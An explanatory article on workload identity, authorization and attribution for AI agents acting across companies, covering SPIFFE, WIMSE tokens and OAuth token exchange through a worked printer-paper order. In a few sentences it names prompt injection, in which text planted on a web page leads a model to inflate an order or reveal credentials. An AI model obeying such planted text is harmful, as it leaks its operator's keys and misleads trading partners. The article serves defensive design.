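# Workload identity and attribution for AI agents acting across organizational boundaries

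## What does it mean to trace an AI agent's action to someone?

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and acts through tools or services until its task ends. The model only returns text. The agent's program gives it the task and some context, uses the reply to choose and call a tool or outside service, and feeds the result back to the model for another round. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent this way and classes it as a workload, the engineering term for a running piece of software. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and continued it under a new name, so its wording may still change.

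Agents often call services that belong to other organizations. When an agent's action there causes a loss, the people affected want to know whose agent it was and who authorized it to act. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, argues that these questions are harder to answer for agents than for traditional software, because agents are cheap to create and cross organizational boundaries.

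*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) concedes that human attackers create the same difficulty, and that investigators can already solve single cases with platform records, payment trails and legal process. The paper's concern is the volume of cases, because each takes its own investigation across several organizations, while one operator can run many agents at machine speed. As a precedent, it cites reports of software vulnerabilities, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) processed a record number in 2025, and its backlog still grew. These figures support the concern only by analogy, since they don't count agent incidents.

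Accounts differ on how much agents from different organizations already interact. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents as already running transactions and chains of sub-agents across organizational boundaries. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose and that customer-facing agents mostly have narrow jobs. Neither group measured how often agents from different organizations interact.

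### An order that goes wrong

Suppose an employee of a retailer tells the company's AI purchasing agent to buy 400 cartons of printer paper. The purchasing agent passes the job to an AI agent at the logistics firm that handles the retailer's deliveries. The logistics agent places the order through a paper supplier's website, where the logistics firm has an account. The supplier has never dealt with the retailer. A week later, 4,000 cartons arrive instead of 400.

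The *operator* of an agent is the person or organization that deploys it and controls its instructions, tools and accounts. The *principal* is the person or organization on whose behalf and authority the agent acts. The retailer is both operator and principal of the purchasing agent, and the employee gives that agent instructions in the retailer's name. The logistics firm operates the logistics agent, but the retailer is its principal on this order because the agent is acting for the retailer.

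Each agent probably also depends on a *model vendor*, the company that hosts the language model and logs the agent's calls against an account. The two firms may well use different vendors. The supplier is the *relying party*, the service that receives an agent's request and must decide whether to trust it. (The logistics firm was a relying party too, a moment earlier, when the purchasing agent's request came in.)

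The extra zero could have many causes. Perhaps the employee typed it, or the purchasing agent took the figure from the wrong line of a stock sheet. The logistics agent may have confused cartons with reams. To inflate the order, someone may have planted text on a web page that one of the agents read. Or a thief may have copied the logistics firm's credential and placed the order without using an agent. These explanations implicate different people, but the order in the supplier's system could look the same in every case.

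### Four questions about one request

*Authentication* establishes who is calling a service, and *authorization* determines what that caller may do. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines authentication as proving control of something, such as a password or a key, that belongs to a particular account. Kasselman and colleagues write that a service first authenticates an agent and then decides whether to allow its request.

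A request can pass the first check and still lack authority. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000, realizes partway through a negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Everyone knows whose agent it was, but the authority it relied on was out of date.

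*Attribution* means linking an observed action to the workload, the operator and the principal behind it, with stated evidence for each link. Chocron and colleagues use the term more narrowly to mean finding the operator who deployed the agent, and their method aims to identify the operator's account with the model vendor. Reid and colleagues split attribution into causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) and principal attribution (who authorized the agent's action). The two may differ in the paper order, because the logistics agent may have introduced the error while acting on the retailer's authority.

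*Liability* is legal responsibility for the act, such as having to pay to ship 3,600 cartons back. Attribution provides facts that help decide who is liable, but it doesn't settle the question. A contract could make the logistics firm pay even if the retailer's employee typed the wrong number.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, treats similar questions separately. It also lists auditing and *non-repudiation*, which means evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an act. It asks the public for advice on questions including how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorization.

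### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Most technical evidence of identity relies on a pair of cryptographic keys, which are very long numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible in practice. To sign an order, the owner's software combines the text of the order with the private key and produces a short string, the digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes 400 to 4,000 in the signed order, the check fails.

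According to NIST, digital signatures show where data came from, protect it against changes, and support non-repudiation. They don't hide the data or prevent replay. Someone who intercepts a signed order can send it again, and the signature will still be valid. Systems therefore usually include a time limit and a unique number in the signed data, and the recipient refuses repeats. A valid signature shows only that whoever made it controlled the private key, so a thief who has the key can make signatures as valid as the owner's.

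A public key has no name attached, so a certificate is used to link the two. It is a statement that a certain key belongs to a certain name, and a certificate authority signs it with its own key. IDESG, an American identity-standards group, defines a certificate authority as a trusted entity that issues and revokes certificates. The recipient may need a second certificate to check the authority's key, and may have to follow a chain of certificates until it reaches an authority it already trusts. If it trusts no authority in the chain, it can't rely on the certificate.

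A token is a string of characters that software attaches to a request to show that it has permission. Many services issue tokens under OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing its password. The usual kind is the bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as a token that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving control of a cryptographic key.

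The supplier's server can check that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the request, but a copy of that token has the same fifteen characters and passes each of these checks. IDESG's glossary describes the same problem with bearer assertions, which are closely related to bearer tokens. The relying party has to assume that whoever presents one is its rightful owner. Encryption protects a token as it crosses the network, but a thief can still steal it from a log file or a badly protected disk. A short life limits the damage, and the sample token in Jones and Hardt lasts an hour. A *sender-constrained token* gives more protection because the sender must also prove control of a matching private key, which a thief would need as well.

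Many agents use an API key, which is weaker than an hour-long token. An API key is a fixed string that a service gives a customer, and it usually stays valid for a long time. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys unsuitable for agents, partly because such a key conveys no identity. Yet Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. If the logistics firm uses one key for a dozen agents and a few scripts, the supplier can use the key to trace a request to the firm, but not to a particular agent or script.

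### The links between a request and a person

Tracing the paper order to someone means joining a series of links, and different parties hold the evidence for them.

| Link | What would establish it for the paper order | Who is likely to hold that |
|---|---|---|
| Request to credential | The token, key or signature that came with the order | The supplier |
| Credential to workload | A record of which running software received that credential | The logistics firm, or whoever issued the credential |
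| Workload to agent run | Logs tying that software to one task, with its instructions and model calls | The logistics firm, and the model vendor for the calls |
| Agent run to operator | The hosting and model accounts behind the run, and the names on them | The hosting company and the model vendor |
| Operator to principal | The purchasing agent's request, and proof that the retailer stood behind it | The logistics firm and the retailer |
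| Principal to legally responsible person | Contracts, company records, the employee's authority to buy | The retailer, and in a dispute a court |

The first link is usually the easiest to establish, because the supplier received the credential. The second depends on how the logistics firm issues credentials. A workload credential, which a system issues to a single running program after checking it, makes this link much stronger than a shared key does.

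The third link concerns an *agent run*, one execution of an agent from its instruction to the end of its task. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the same agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. A workload credential can tell these apart, but it shows only that a trusted process sent the request and doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. Reid and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an agent serves several principals and the organization's records don't show which principal each task was for. If the logistics agent handled forty customers that morning, its operator might know that it placed the order but not for whom.

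The model vendor's records can help establish the fourth link. Chocron and colleagues assume that a vendor keeps the input and output of each model call for a limited time, along with the call's time, session and account. If an operator runs a model on its own machines, no one else holds such a log. An account is also only a registration, so an investigator needs the vendor's customer records to connect it to a person, and may need legal process to obtain them.

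Establishing the fifth link means repeating the earlier steps in the table. The logistics firm knows that the sender of a request identified itself as the retailer's purchasing agent. To show that the retailer really sent the request, the firm has to establish which credential came with it, which workload held that credential, which run produced the request, and on whose instruction. Engineers call the sequence of principals and agents through which authority reached the acting agent a *delegation chain*. Every further agent in the chain adds another round of links, and another company often holds the evidence for them.

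The series has to end with a human being or an organization, because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, agents have no legal personhood.

Even a complete series might not explain the extra zero. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways causal attribution fails: parts of the record may be missing, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may have been no decisive step. As an example of the third, suppose the order for 400 cartons had grown to 480, rather than 4,000, because the purchasing agent rounded up to whole pallets and the logistics agent then rounded up to a full truck. Both choices were reasonable, and only the two together produced the surplus.

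### What the supplier can see

The supplier has the order, which lists the product, quantity, and delivery address. It also knows when the order arrived, which network address it came from, and that the credential belonged to the logistics firm's account. The supplier may be able to guess the retailer from the delivery address, but many goods go to warehouses that the retailer doesn't own.

The supplier can't see the employee's instruction, the messages between the two agents, or the text that either model produced. Unless the logistics firm marks its automated orders, the supplier may not know that an agent was involved. It also can't tell which company hosted the model. Chocron and colleagues treat this as the core of the problem. An affected service has records of what an agent did to it, but those records don't show the model vendor, the session, or the account behind the agent.

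The vendor, by contrast, has the model's input and output text, filed under an account, but doesn't observe the order that followed. If someone complains about 4,000 cartons, the vendor has no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at the time. Evidence was similarly divided in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion was attributed only after Hugging Face's inquiry and OpenAI's came together.

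### Why organizational boundaries make this harder

If the employee, both agents and the paper warehouse all belonged to one company, that company could obtain most of the missing evidence. One administrator could give every agent its own identity, name an owner for each, and keep all the logs in one place. Reid and colleagues consider both causal and principal attribution tractable in that setting, and say that mature standards already exist for tying agents to accountable principals. When a company can't attribute an agent's action, it is usually because it hasn't put the controls in place.

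The paper order crosses two boundaries, and no administrator has authority on both sides of either one. The supplier can close the logistics firm's account, but it can't make the firm keep records, hand them over or stop the agent. The companies share no log. Each records its own part under its own identifiers, and the supplier's order number may appear nowhere in the retailer's files. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, in which nobody can join the records even if every organization logged its agents properly. The supplier and the retailer also have no contract with each other, so neither has promised to preserve evidence, answer the other's questions or accept an agent's orders as binding.

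Shared rules can partly fix this. A marketplace can require its members to use a common identity system and sign records of their agents' actions. A signature commits the member to one version of events, which makes it awkward to produce another later, but as Reid and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the action happened.

No one has the standing to impose such rules on the open internet. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but no comparable issuer exists for agents that people host themselves, and an agent that has behaved badly can return under a new name. NIST's first project, described by Booth and colleagues, is limited to agents inside enterprises, where more control and visibility are possible, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

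Some parties also have legitimate reasons to withhold their names. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that an individual or small business running an agent has an interest in not revealing its legal identity to every platform and trading partner the agent deals with. A retailer might not want a supplier to learn who its customers' carriers are buying for, or how much paper the retailer uses in a month.

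## How does a piece of software prove what it is to another organization?

When the retailer's purchasing agent asks the logistics firm to order paper, the firm needs evidence that the request came from that agent. A *workload identity* provides better evidence than a shared API key. It is a name for a running piece of software, backed by a credential that proves the software holds that name.

The main standard for such names is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It predates current AI agents, and engineers mostly use it to let programs inside a large cloud system recognize each other. SPIFFE is a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software. Kasselman and colleagues consider it mature and widely deployed, and build on it for AI agents.

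### Names and trust domains

A SPIFFE name looks like a web address and has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The retailer's purchasing agent might be named `spiffe://agents.retailer.example/purchasing/paper`. The first part is the *trust domain*, the set of workloads whose identities one authority issues. A trust domain usually covers an organization or part of one. The path identifies a workload within that domain. Administrators decide what the paths mean. Some include the service and its environment in the path, while others use a random string and keep the details in a separate register.

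Trust domain names have no central registry. According to SPIFFE, no authority ties a name to a legal entity or checks that the entity has a right to it, so two organizations can choose the same name. A stranger could therefore set up its own `agents.retailer.example`, but it couldn't fool anyone who already holds the retailer's public keys. Each trust domain signs with its own keys, so the stranger's signatures would fail verification against the retailer's.

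The credential, which SPIFFE calls an SVID, contains the workload's name, a signature from the trust domain's authority and usually a public key. The workload keeps the matching private key.

### How the software gets its first credential

Before issuing a credential, the authority has to know which program is requesting it. It can find out through *attestation*, which means checking evidence about the workload and its machine. It issues the credential only if the evidence matches what it expects. This avoids giving each program a password, which would need protecting and would let a thief who copied it obtain the credential too.

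SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, a widely used implementation of the standard, does this. A central server holds the trust domain's signing keys, and a helper program runs on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, but it is unrelated to AI.) The server also keeps registration entries, each of which pairs a name with the properties a program must have to receive it. The retailer's administrator might reserve the purchasing agent's name for a program that runs under a particular user account, on a particular group of machines rented from Amazon.

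The process then runs as follows:

1. The helper starts up, obtains an identity document for its machine from Amazon and sends it to the server.
2. The server asks Amazon whether the document is genuine. It may also ask for further details, such as which group the machine belongs to. If all is well, it issues the helper a credential of its own.
3. The helper uses that credential to fetch the registration entries for its machine. It requests a certificate for each name on the list, and the server signs them.
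4. The purchasing agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It needs no password and doesn't have to know its own name.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties, such as its user account or file path.
6. If the properties match an entry, the helper gives the purchasing agent the certificate and private key for that name.

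The first two steps attest the machine, and the last three attest the workload. A machine outside the cloud can instead prove its identity with, for example, a private key in a security chip or a one-time code that an administrator enters at installation.

SPIFFE uses short-lived keys and certificates, which are replaced frequently and automatically. Kasselman and colleagues regard this as an alternative to revocation. If the retailer retires the purchasing agent, it can stop renewing the agent's certificate and let the last one expire. They also want the agent and its surroundings checked at each renewal, so that a program that no longer qualifies loses its name.

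All this evidence concerns a process and a machine. SPIRE can confirm that the program runs under the right account in the right place, but the properties listed in its documentation don't include which language model the program calls or what instructions it gives the model. SPIFFE also relies on the operator to isolate workloads well enough that one can't steal another's credentials. For AI agents, Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the credentials. Otherwise, text planted on a web page could cause the model to reveal them. The ordinary code around the model holds the key and signs instead.

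### Proof in the connection and proof in the message

A workload with a certificate normally proves its identity through mutual TLS, a form of the protocol that encrypts web connections. Both sides present certificates, whereas usually only the server does, and each proves that it controls the matching private key as the connection opens. The logistics firm can then attribute every request on that connection to the same workload.

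Large services usually put a proxy or load balancer in front of the program that handles a request. It decrypts the incoming traffic and opens a second connection to that program. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the retailer's agent has therefore proved its identity to the proxy and not to the ordering program.

The token form of a SPIFFE credential doesn't have this weakness. It is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of signed text that travels inside the request, so a proxy can pass it along. But it is a bearer token, so SPIFFE advises using certificates whenever possible and tokens only when necessary, such as when there is a proxy between the two workloads.

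The IETF working group WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is drafting a token that can pass through proxies but is not a bearer token. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines this Workload Identity Token, which is signed by the issuer and mainly contains the workload's name, its public key and an expiry time. The sample token in the draft lasts an hour. A recipient must not accept a token alone, because the sender also has to prove control of the matching private key. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* now lists a version of this token alongside the two older forms.

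The proof can take the form of a second token, which Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, specify. The workload makes a new one for a message and signs it with its private key. The proof token contains:

- the audience, normally the web address that the request is going to;
- an expiry time, minutes or seconds away;
- a unique identifier, to prevent replay;
- a hash of the identity token, meaning a short fingerprint that would change if the token did;
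- hashes of any other tokens in the request, such as one showing which user the agent is acting for.

When the purchasing agent's request arrives, the logistics firm's server first checks the identity token against the retailer's public signing key. It then takes the agent's public key from the token and uses it to check the signature on the proof. Next, it confirms that the proof is addressed to it and hasn't expired, and that the hash matches. Campbell and Schwenkschuster also recommend, but don't require, checking that the server hasn't seen the proof's identifier before, because a service that runs on many servers may struggle to keep a shared list of identifiers. Without that list, an attacker who can choose which server receives a copied request may find one that hasn't seen the original.

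A larger gap is that none of the proof's standard fields depends on the body of the request, which here is the order itself. A malicious proxy could change 400 cartons to 4,000 and the proof would still pass every check. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that their token does not protect against an actively malicious machine in the middle. WIMSE's other method, HTTP Message Signatures, can also cover the body, and a later section explains it.

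| Form of proof | What the workload does | Does it survive a proxy? | Use of an intercepted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate with mutual TLS | Proves control of its private key when the connection opens | No, it ends at the proxy | None without the private key |
| JWT alone | Presents the token | Yes | Full use until the token expires |
| Identity token with proof token | Signs a new proof for the message | Yes, though the proxy could alter the body | A request to the same address, for a few minutes, if the recipient misses the repeat |

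Many systems combine these methods. The retailer's agent might use an ordinary encrypted connection as far as the logistics firm's proxy, and include the two tokens in its request so that the program behind the proxy can check them. The details are still changing. In the August 2026 version, the proof token goes where a request normally carries a bearer token, so that nobody can send both there and have the recipient rely on the weaker one. Kasselman and colleagues, writing in July, still describe a separate place for it.

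### Checking another organization's workloads

So far, the retailer's public signing keys are the only thing the logistics firm has needed that it wouldn't have by default. In SPIFFE, a trust domain's set of these keys is called a *bundle*, and obtaining another domain's bundle and using it to check credentials is called *federation*. SPIFFE lists federation between companies as one of its three core uses.

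The retailer publishes its bundle at a web address. An administrator at the logistics firm enters that address and the method for authenticating it, which is either an ordinary web certificate or a SPIFFE credential. The administrator also enters the name of the trust domain that the keys belong to, because the bundle doesn't include it. The firm's identity server then downloads the keys and distributes them to the programs that need them.

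If the retailer also wants to verify the logistics agent, it does the same in the other direction. SPIFFE's *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* gives an example in which two SPIRE servers fetch each other's bundles so that a stock-quote website and the service behind it can authenticate each other.

Once the companies have done this, they don't need to arrange anything else for the paper order. The logistics firm reads the trust domain in the purchasing agent's name, selects the retailer's bundle and checks the credential against it. If the check succeeds, the firm looks up the agent's full name in its own list of who may place orders.

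The firm must keep each customer's bundle separate. If it merged them into one set of keys, any customer could sign a credential in another customer's name and the firm would accept it.

Keys change, so the logistics firm also has to fetch new copies of the bundle. SPIFFE lets the publisher suggest how often, and otherwise recommends a default of around five minutes. The sample bundle in the standard has an interval of 28 days. An interval that long may be fine for routine key changes, but if someone stole the retailer's signing key the day after a refresh, the logistics firm could keep accepting forged credentials for almost four weeks after the retailer had removed the key.

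### What the logistics firm takes on trust

A successful check shows that someone with the retailer's signing key issued this name to whoever controls the agent's private key. The logistics firm depends on the retailer, or on its own care in setting up the connection, for everything else.

First, the keys must belong to the retailer. By default, a SPIRE server signs its own root certificate, so no outside authority vouches for it. The firm relies on having received the right address through a contract or another reliable channel.

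The logistics firm also relies on the retailer to have given the name to the right program. It can't see the registration entries or watch the attestation. SPIFFE permits an administrator to let any process on a certain group of machines use a certain name, so a forgotten script could hold the purchasing agent's name without violating the standard. An intruder who took over the issuer could create valid credentials for every name in the retailer's trust domain.

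Recipients should be more cautious about extra information in a credential. Suppose the retailer's credential includes a statement that a particular employee approved the order. The logistics firm didn't see the employee log in, and a compromised issuer could name any employee. SPIFFE advises recipients to decide case by case which statements from a foreign trust domain to believe. The two companies also have to agree on what the statements mean, since an "admin" at the retailer isn't an admin at the logistics firm. A statement that was true when the credential was issued may also be out of date an hour later if the employee has changed jobs.

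A carelessly issued name may identify the wrong program, but it still identifies the retailer that issued it. That may be enough for the firm to send a bill or a complaint, though it is much less useful for finding out what caused an error in the order.

The paper supplier has no relationship with the retailer, so it can't use this kind of federation because nobody has given it the settings. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes that, if the trust domain is also an internet domain name, the recipient can look for the keys at a fixed location on that domain's website. This shows that whoever controls the domain published the keys. It doesn't establish trust, a distinction the draft makes under the heading "Discovery Is Not Trust", so the supplier would still have to decide whether to sell to a company it had never heard of. If the retailer let its domain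 expire and someone else registered it, the new owner could also impersonate any of the retailer's workloads to anyone who looked up the keys this way.

### Is an agent just another workload?

Kasselman and colleagues think an agent can be treated like any other program, at least for identity. It calls other services, so it needs a name and a credential, and existing standards can supply both. Their draft requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name. Access rules, delegation and audit records all refer to that name, so it has to stay the same for the life of the identity. Campbell and colleagues similarly allow only one workload identifier per credential, so that nobody has to guess which of several names a decision was based on. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also builds on WIMSE to give agents their own identities.

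In the white paper *Agentic Communication Networks*, network researchers Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent may not be identical to any host, user, device or service. It may run across several devices, move between them, and act for different principals under different authority. The system at the other end needs to know which agent is acting, for whom, with what permission and on what task.

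The paper order lends this objection some support. Under SPIFFE's definition, a workload may consist of many running copies, which can all share one name. If the retailer runs twenty copies of its purchasing agent under one name and one misreads a stock sheet, the name doesn't identify that copy or the employee who instructed it. The name can also stay the same when the model vendor releases a new version or someone at the retailer rewrites the agent's prompt, though either change may make the next run behave quite differently. Ordinary software also changes under a stable name, but usually because its owner installed a new version, whereas an agent's behavior can change because of a document it read.

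The best defense of workload identity is that a name was never meant to contain all this. Separate tokens can identify the user or the transaction, and the proof token can bind them to the message. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) lets the issuer name a whole service or a single running copy, so the retailer could name each of its twenty agents separately. If the name changed with every edit to the prompt, the logistics firm would have to keep updating its access rules, and it couldn't easily tell whether Tuesday's agent was the one it had dealt with on Monday.

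Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, applies this idea to platforms that host many agents per customer. People on such platforms create an agent for a chat channel or a software project, but usually have no authority to set up credentials with outside services. So in practice all the customer's agents share one credential, which brings back the problem of shared API keys. Carleton proposes that the platform give each agent a permanent, meaningless identifier and put everything else, such as its display name, role and channel, in separate fields that can change. Carleton works at Anthropic but isn't presenting a company position. The draft is early, and its section on attribution is mostly a note of work to be done.

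The critics' best answer is that those separate fields may be ignored by another organization. Campbell and colleagues let companies add any fields to an identity token in a closed environment. In other environments, new fields need public registration, and a recipient must ignore any that it doesn't understand. The logistics firm could receive a name that it can verify and a run number that its software discards. If the firm does read the run number, it has to trust the issuer that the number is correct. Kasselman and colleagues would allow the issuer to check an agent's configuration before granting a credential, but they don't require any particular check, and the prompt could change a minute later.

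Li and colleagues want networks to take account of an agent's principal, authority and task as standard. They suggest, for example, that data packets could include an agent ID and a task ID. These are research proposals, and they accept that networks shouldn't see an agent's full reasoning or private content.

The critics are right about what the name leaves out, but that is a better reason to add records than to replace the name. Workload identity lets the logistics firm trace a credential to the retailer's purchasing software. To trace the request to one run and one employee, the retailer needs logs that connect them to it. The proof token's unique identifier could help, since both companies have it. If the logistics firm stored it with the order and the retailer stored it with the agent run, they could match the two records. They should store only the identifier, because Campbell and Schwenkschuster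 forbid logging whole proof tokens by default, in case someone finds one in a log and replays it.

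## How is authority passed from a person to an agent, and from agent to agent?

A workload credential lets the purchasing agent prove its name to the logistics firm, but it doesn't show that anyone at the retailer wanted paper. The employee therefore has to give the purchasing agent authority in a form the logistics firm can check. The purchasing agent then has to pass some of that authority on to the logistics agent.

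### How a person authorizes an agent

In OAuth, the standard for giving software limited access to an account, an *authorization server* asks people for approval and issues tokens to the software they approve. Suppose the logistics firm runs one, and the employee has a customer account there. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the following flow for this situation:

1. The purchasing agent sends the employee's browser to the authorization server with a request for permission to place orders.
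2. The employee logs in, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent with a temporary code.
4. The agent gives the server this code and proves its own identity with its workload credential.
5. The server returns an access token, which the agent attaches to its orders.

The agent never sees the password, and a thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the agent's credential. If the access token is a JWT, its main fields might look like this:

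```
{
  "iss": "https://login.logistics.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.logistics.example",
  "sub": "dana@retailer.example",
  "client_id": "spiffe://agents.retailer.example/purchasing/paper",
  "scope": "orders:create"
}
```

The `sub` field (for "subject") identifies the employee and `client_id` identifies the agent, so the logistics firm can log both. The other fields give the server that issued the token, the service it is for, and what it permits. An agent can also get a token on its own behalf, for example to reorder stock every night. That token doesn't name a person, so anyone tracing an order has to ask the operator who set up the job.

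The permission in this token covers orders in general and isn't limited to paper or to 400 cartons. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request a narrower permission, such as ordering one product up to a maximum quantity.

### Delegation, impersonation and token exchange

The logistics agent now has to order the paper from the supplier. It can't forward the employee's token, which is valid only at the logistics firm. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding tokens in any case, because it makes them easier to steal. The agent can instead trade the token for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define a method for this in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard that engineers usually call RFC 8693.

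The logistics agent sends its firm's authorization server the token it received, called the *subject token*. It can also send an *actor token*, which identifies the agent itself. If it sends only the subject token, the new token identifies only the employee. This is *impersonation*, and it makes the agent "indistinguishable" from the employee to the supplier. If the agent sends both tokens, the server may issue one that identifies both the employee and the agent, depending on its policy. This is *delegation*, in which the agent keeps its own identity while using someone else's authority.

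Suppose for now that the supplier accepts tokens from the logistics firm's server. The two methods would leave different entries in the supplier's log:

| Method | Entry in the supplier's log |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | `dana@retailer.example` ordered 4,000 cartons |
| Delegation | `spiffe://logistics.example/ordering`, acting for `dana@retailer.example`, ordered 4,000 cartons |

If the agent impersonates an employee, the supplier would probably send its complaint to that employee, who has never visited its website. The logistics firm might have a record of what happened, but the standard doesn't require one. The supplier knows which agent to ask about if the employee's authority was delegated instead.

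The purchasing agent is missing from both entries, although it took part. The standard can include it by placing one actor field, `act`, inside another:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.logistics.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "sub": "dana@retailer.example",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://logistics.example/ordering",
    "act": {
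      "sub": "spiffe://agents.retailer.example/purchasing/paper"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field still identifies the employee. The outer `act` identifies the logistics agent, which is making the request, and the inner `act` identifies the purchasing agent, which acted before it. A third agent would add another layer, with the earliest actor always the deepest. The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is noon UTC on December 5, 2026.

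According to Jones and colleagues, the supplier must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when it makes an access decision, and earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the supplier had banned the purchasing agent, the standard wouldn't let it use that agent's presence in the inner field as a reason to refuse the order. The nested fields record the history of earlier actors, so they are more useful to an investigator than to the software that accepts orders.

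That history is only as reliable as the server that wrote it. The standard requires the server to validate both tokens, but not to check that they belong to the same task. The logistics agent may hold tokens from forty customers. If a bug or an intruder made it submit another customer's token for the paper order, the server could find both tokens valid and sign a false history. An optional field, `may_act`, can state who may act for the subject, but it wouldn't help here because both customers had authorized the same agent. It is also hard to fill in ahead of time if the purchasing agent chooses its subcontractors as it works.

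### Crossing into another organization

A supplier usually accepts tokens only from its own authorization server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the logistics agent could get one. The agent finds the supplier's authorization server, then asks its own firm's server to exchange the token it holds for a *grant*, a signed statement addressed to the supplier's server. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's server, which checks the signature and returns an access token that the agent can use to place the order. In the draft's examples, the grant and the access token each last one minute.

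This requires the supplier's server to have the logistics firm's public key and to accept the firm's right to issue grants. When a chain crosses several boundaries, the procedure is repeated at each one. The logistics firm would check a grant from the retailer, and the supplier would check a grant from the logistics firm. The supplier doesn't have to trust the retailer, but it has to trust the logistics firm to report accurately what the retailer authorized.

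Both servers may also add, remove or change fields. This is useful when the same person has different usernames at two companies, or when a bank doesn't need to tell a payment company everything it knows about a customer. But in the paper order, the changes could remove the retailer altogether. The draft requires the supplier's server to refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject, and the supplier has no record of the retailer's employee. The logistics firm could get the order through by making its own account the subject. The supplier would then see the retailer only if the firm added it in another field, and the draft doesn't define a format for that.

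A variant of this method suits the boundary between the retailer and the logistics firm better. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) builds on single sign-on, in which employees log in to outside services through their own company's *identity provider*. If the retailer's staff already log in to the logistics firm this way, the firm trusts the retailer's identity provider to identify them. The draft extends that trust to software. The purchasing agent shows the provider evidence that the employee has logged in, receives a grant, and exchanges it at the logistics firm for an access token.

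In this version, the retailer's identity provider decides whether to allow the connection, so the employee doesn't approve anything at the logistics firm. This helps with attribution. In the ordinary OAuth flow, as Parecki and colleagues point out, the identity provider can't detect that one application has gained access to another. With their method, the retailer can record or block such connections in one place.

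*Transaction tokens* are used inside a company. The logistics firm's ordering system may consist of a dozen small services that call each other. If they all passed along the original access token, anyone who found it in a log file could use it for a different order. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging it on arrival for a transaction token, which contains the caller's identity, a unique transaction number and details such as the amount. Nobody can use that token for another transaction or a different amount.

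A transaction token stays inside its trust domain, partly because it may reveal how the company's systems work. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a draft that would let the logistics firm exchange the token for a grant to the supplier. The firm's authorization server would remove whatever the supplier doesn't need and sign the rest. DeCock, an engineer at Duende, which sells identity software, counts the draft among the summer's three main developments in identity standards.

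| Mechanism | Trust it assumes | Where it fits in the paper order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and authorization chaining | The supplier's server trusts the logistics firm's keys and its right to issue grants | Logistics firm to supplier | Approved, and in the queue for publication as a standard in August 2026, according to Schwenkschuster and colleagues |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | The logistics firm already trusts the retailer's identity provider for single sign-on | Retailer to logistics firm | Working-group draft, revised in May 2026 |
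| Transaction token | All services in the trust domain trust the same issuer | Inside the logistics firm | Draft |
| Transaction token exchanged for a grant | The same as for chaining | Logistics firm to supplier | Early draft, revised in summer 2026, according to DeCock |

Companies have begun implementing these specifications before they are final. An April 2026 IETF write-up on the chaining draft lists implementations by Okta, Auth0, Ping Identity and Keycloak, several of which use the single sign-on variant.

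### Keeping authority from growing

Each of these mechanisms handles one exchange at a time, and a chain of agents may need many. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company independently check a whole chain that comes from outside the company. Reece is a consultant, and the text is an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted. It proposes requirements but no solution.

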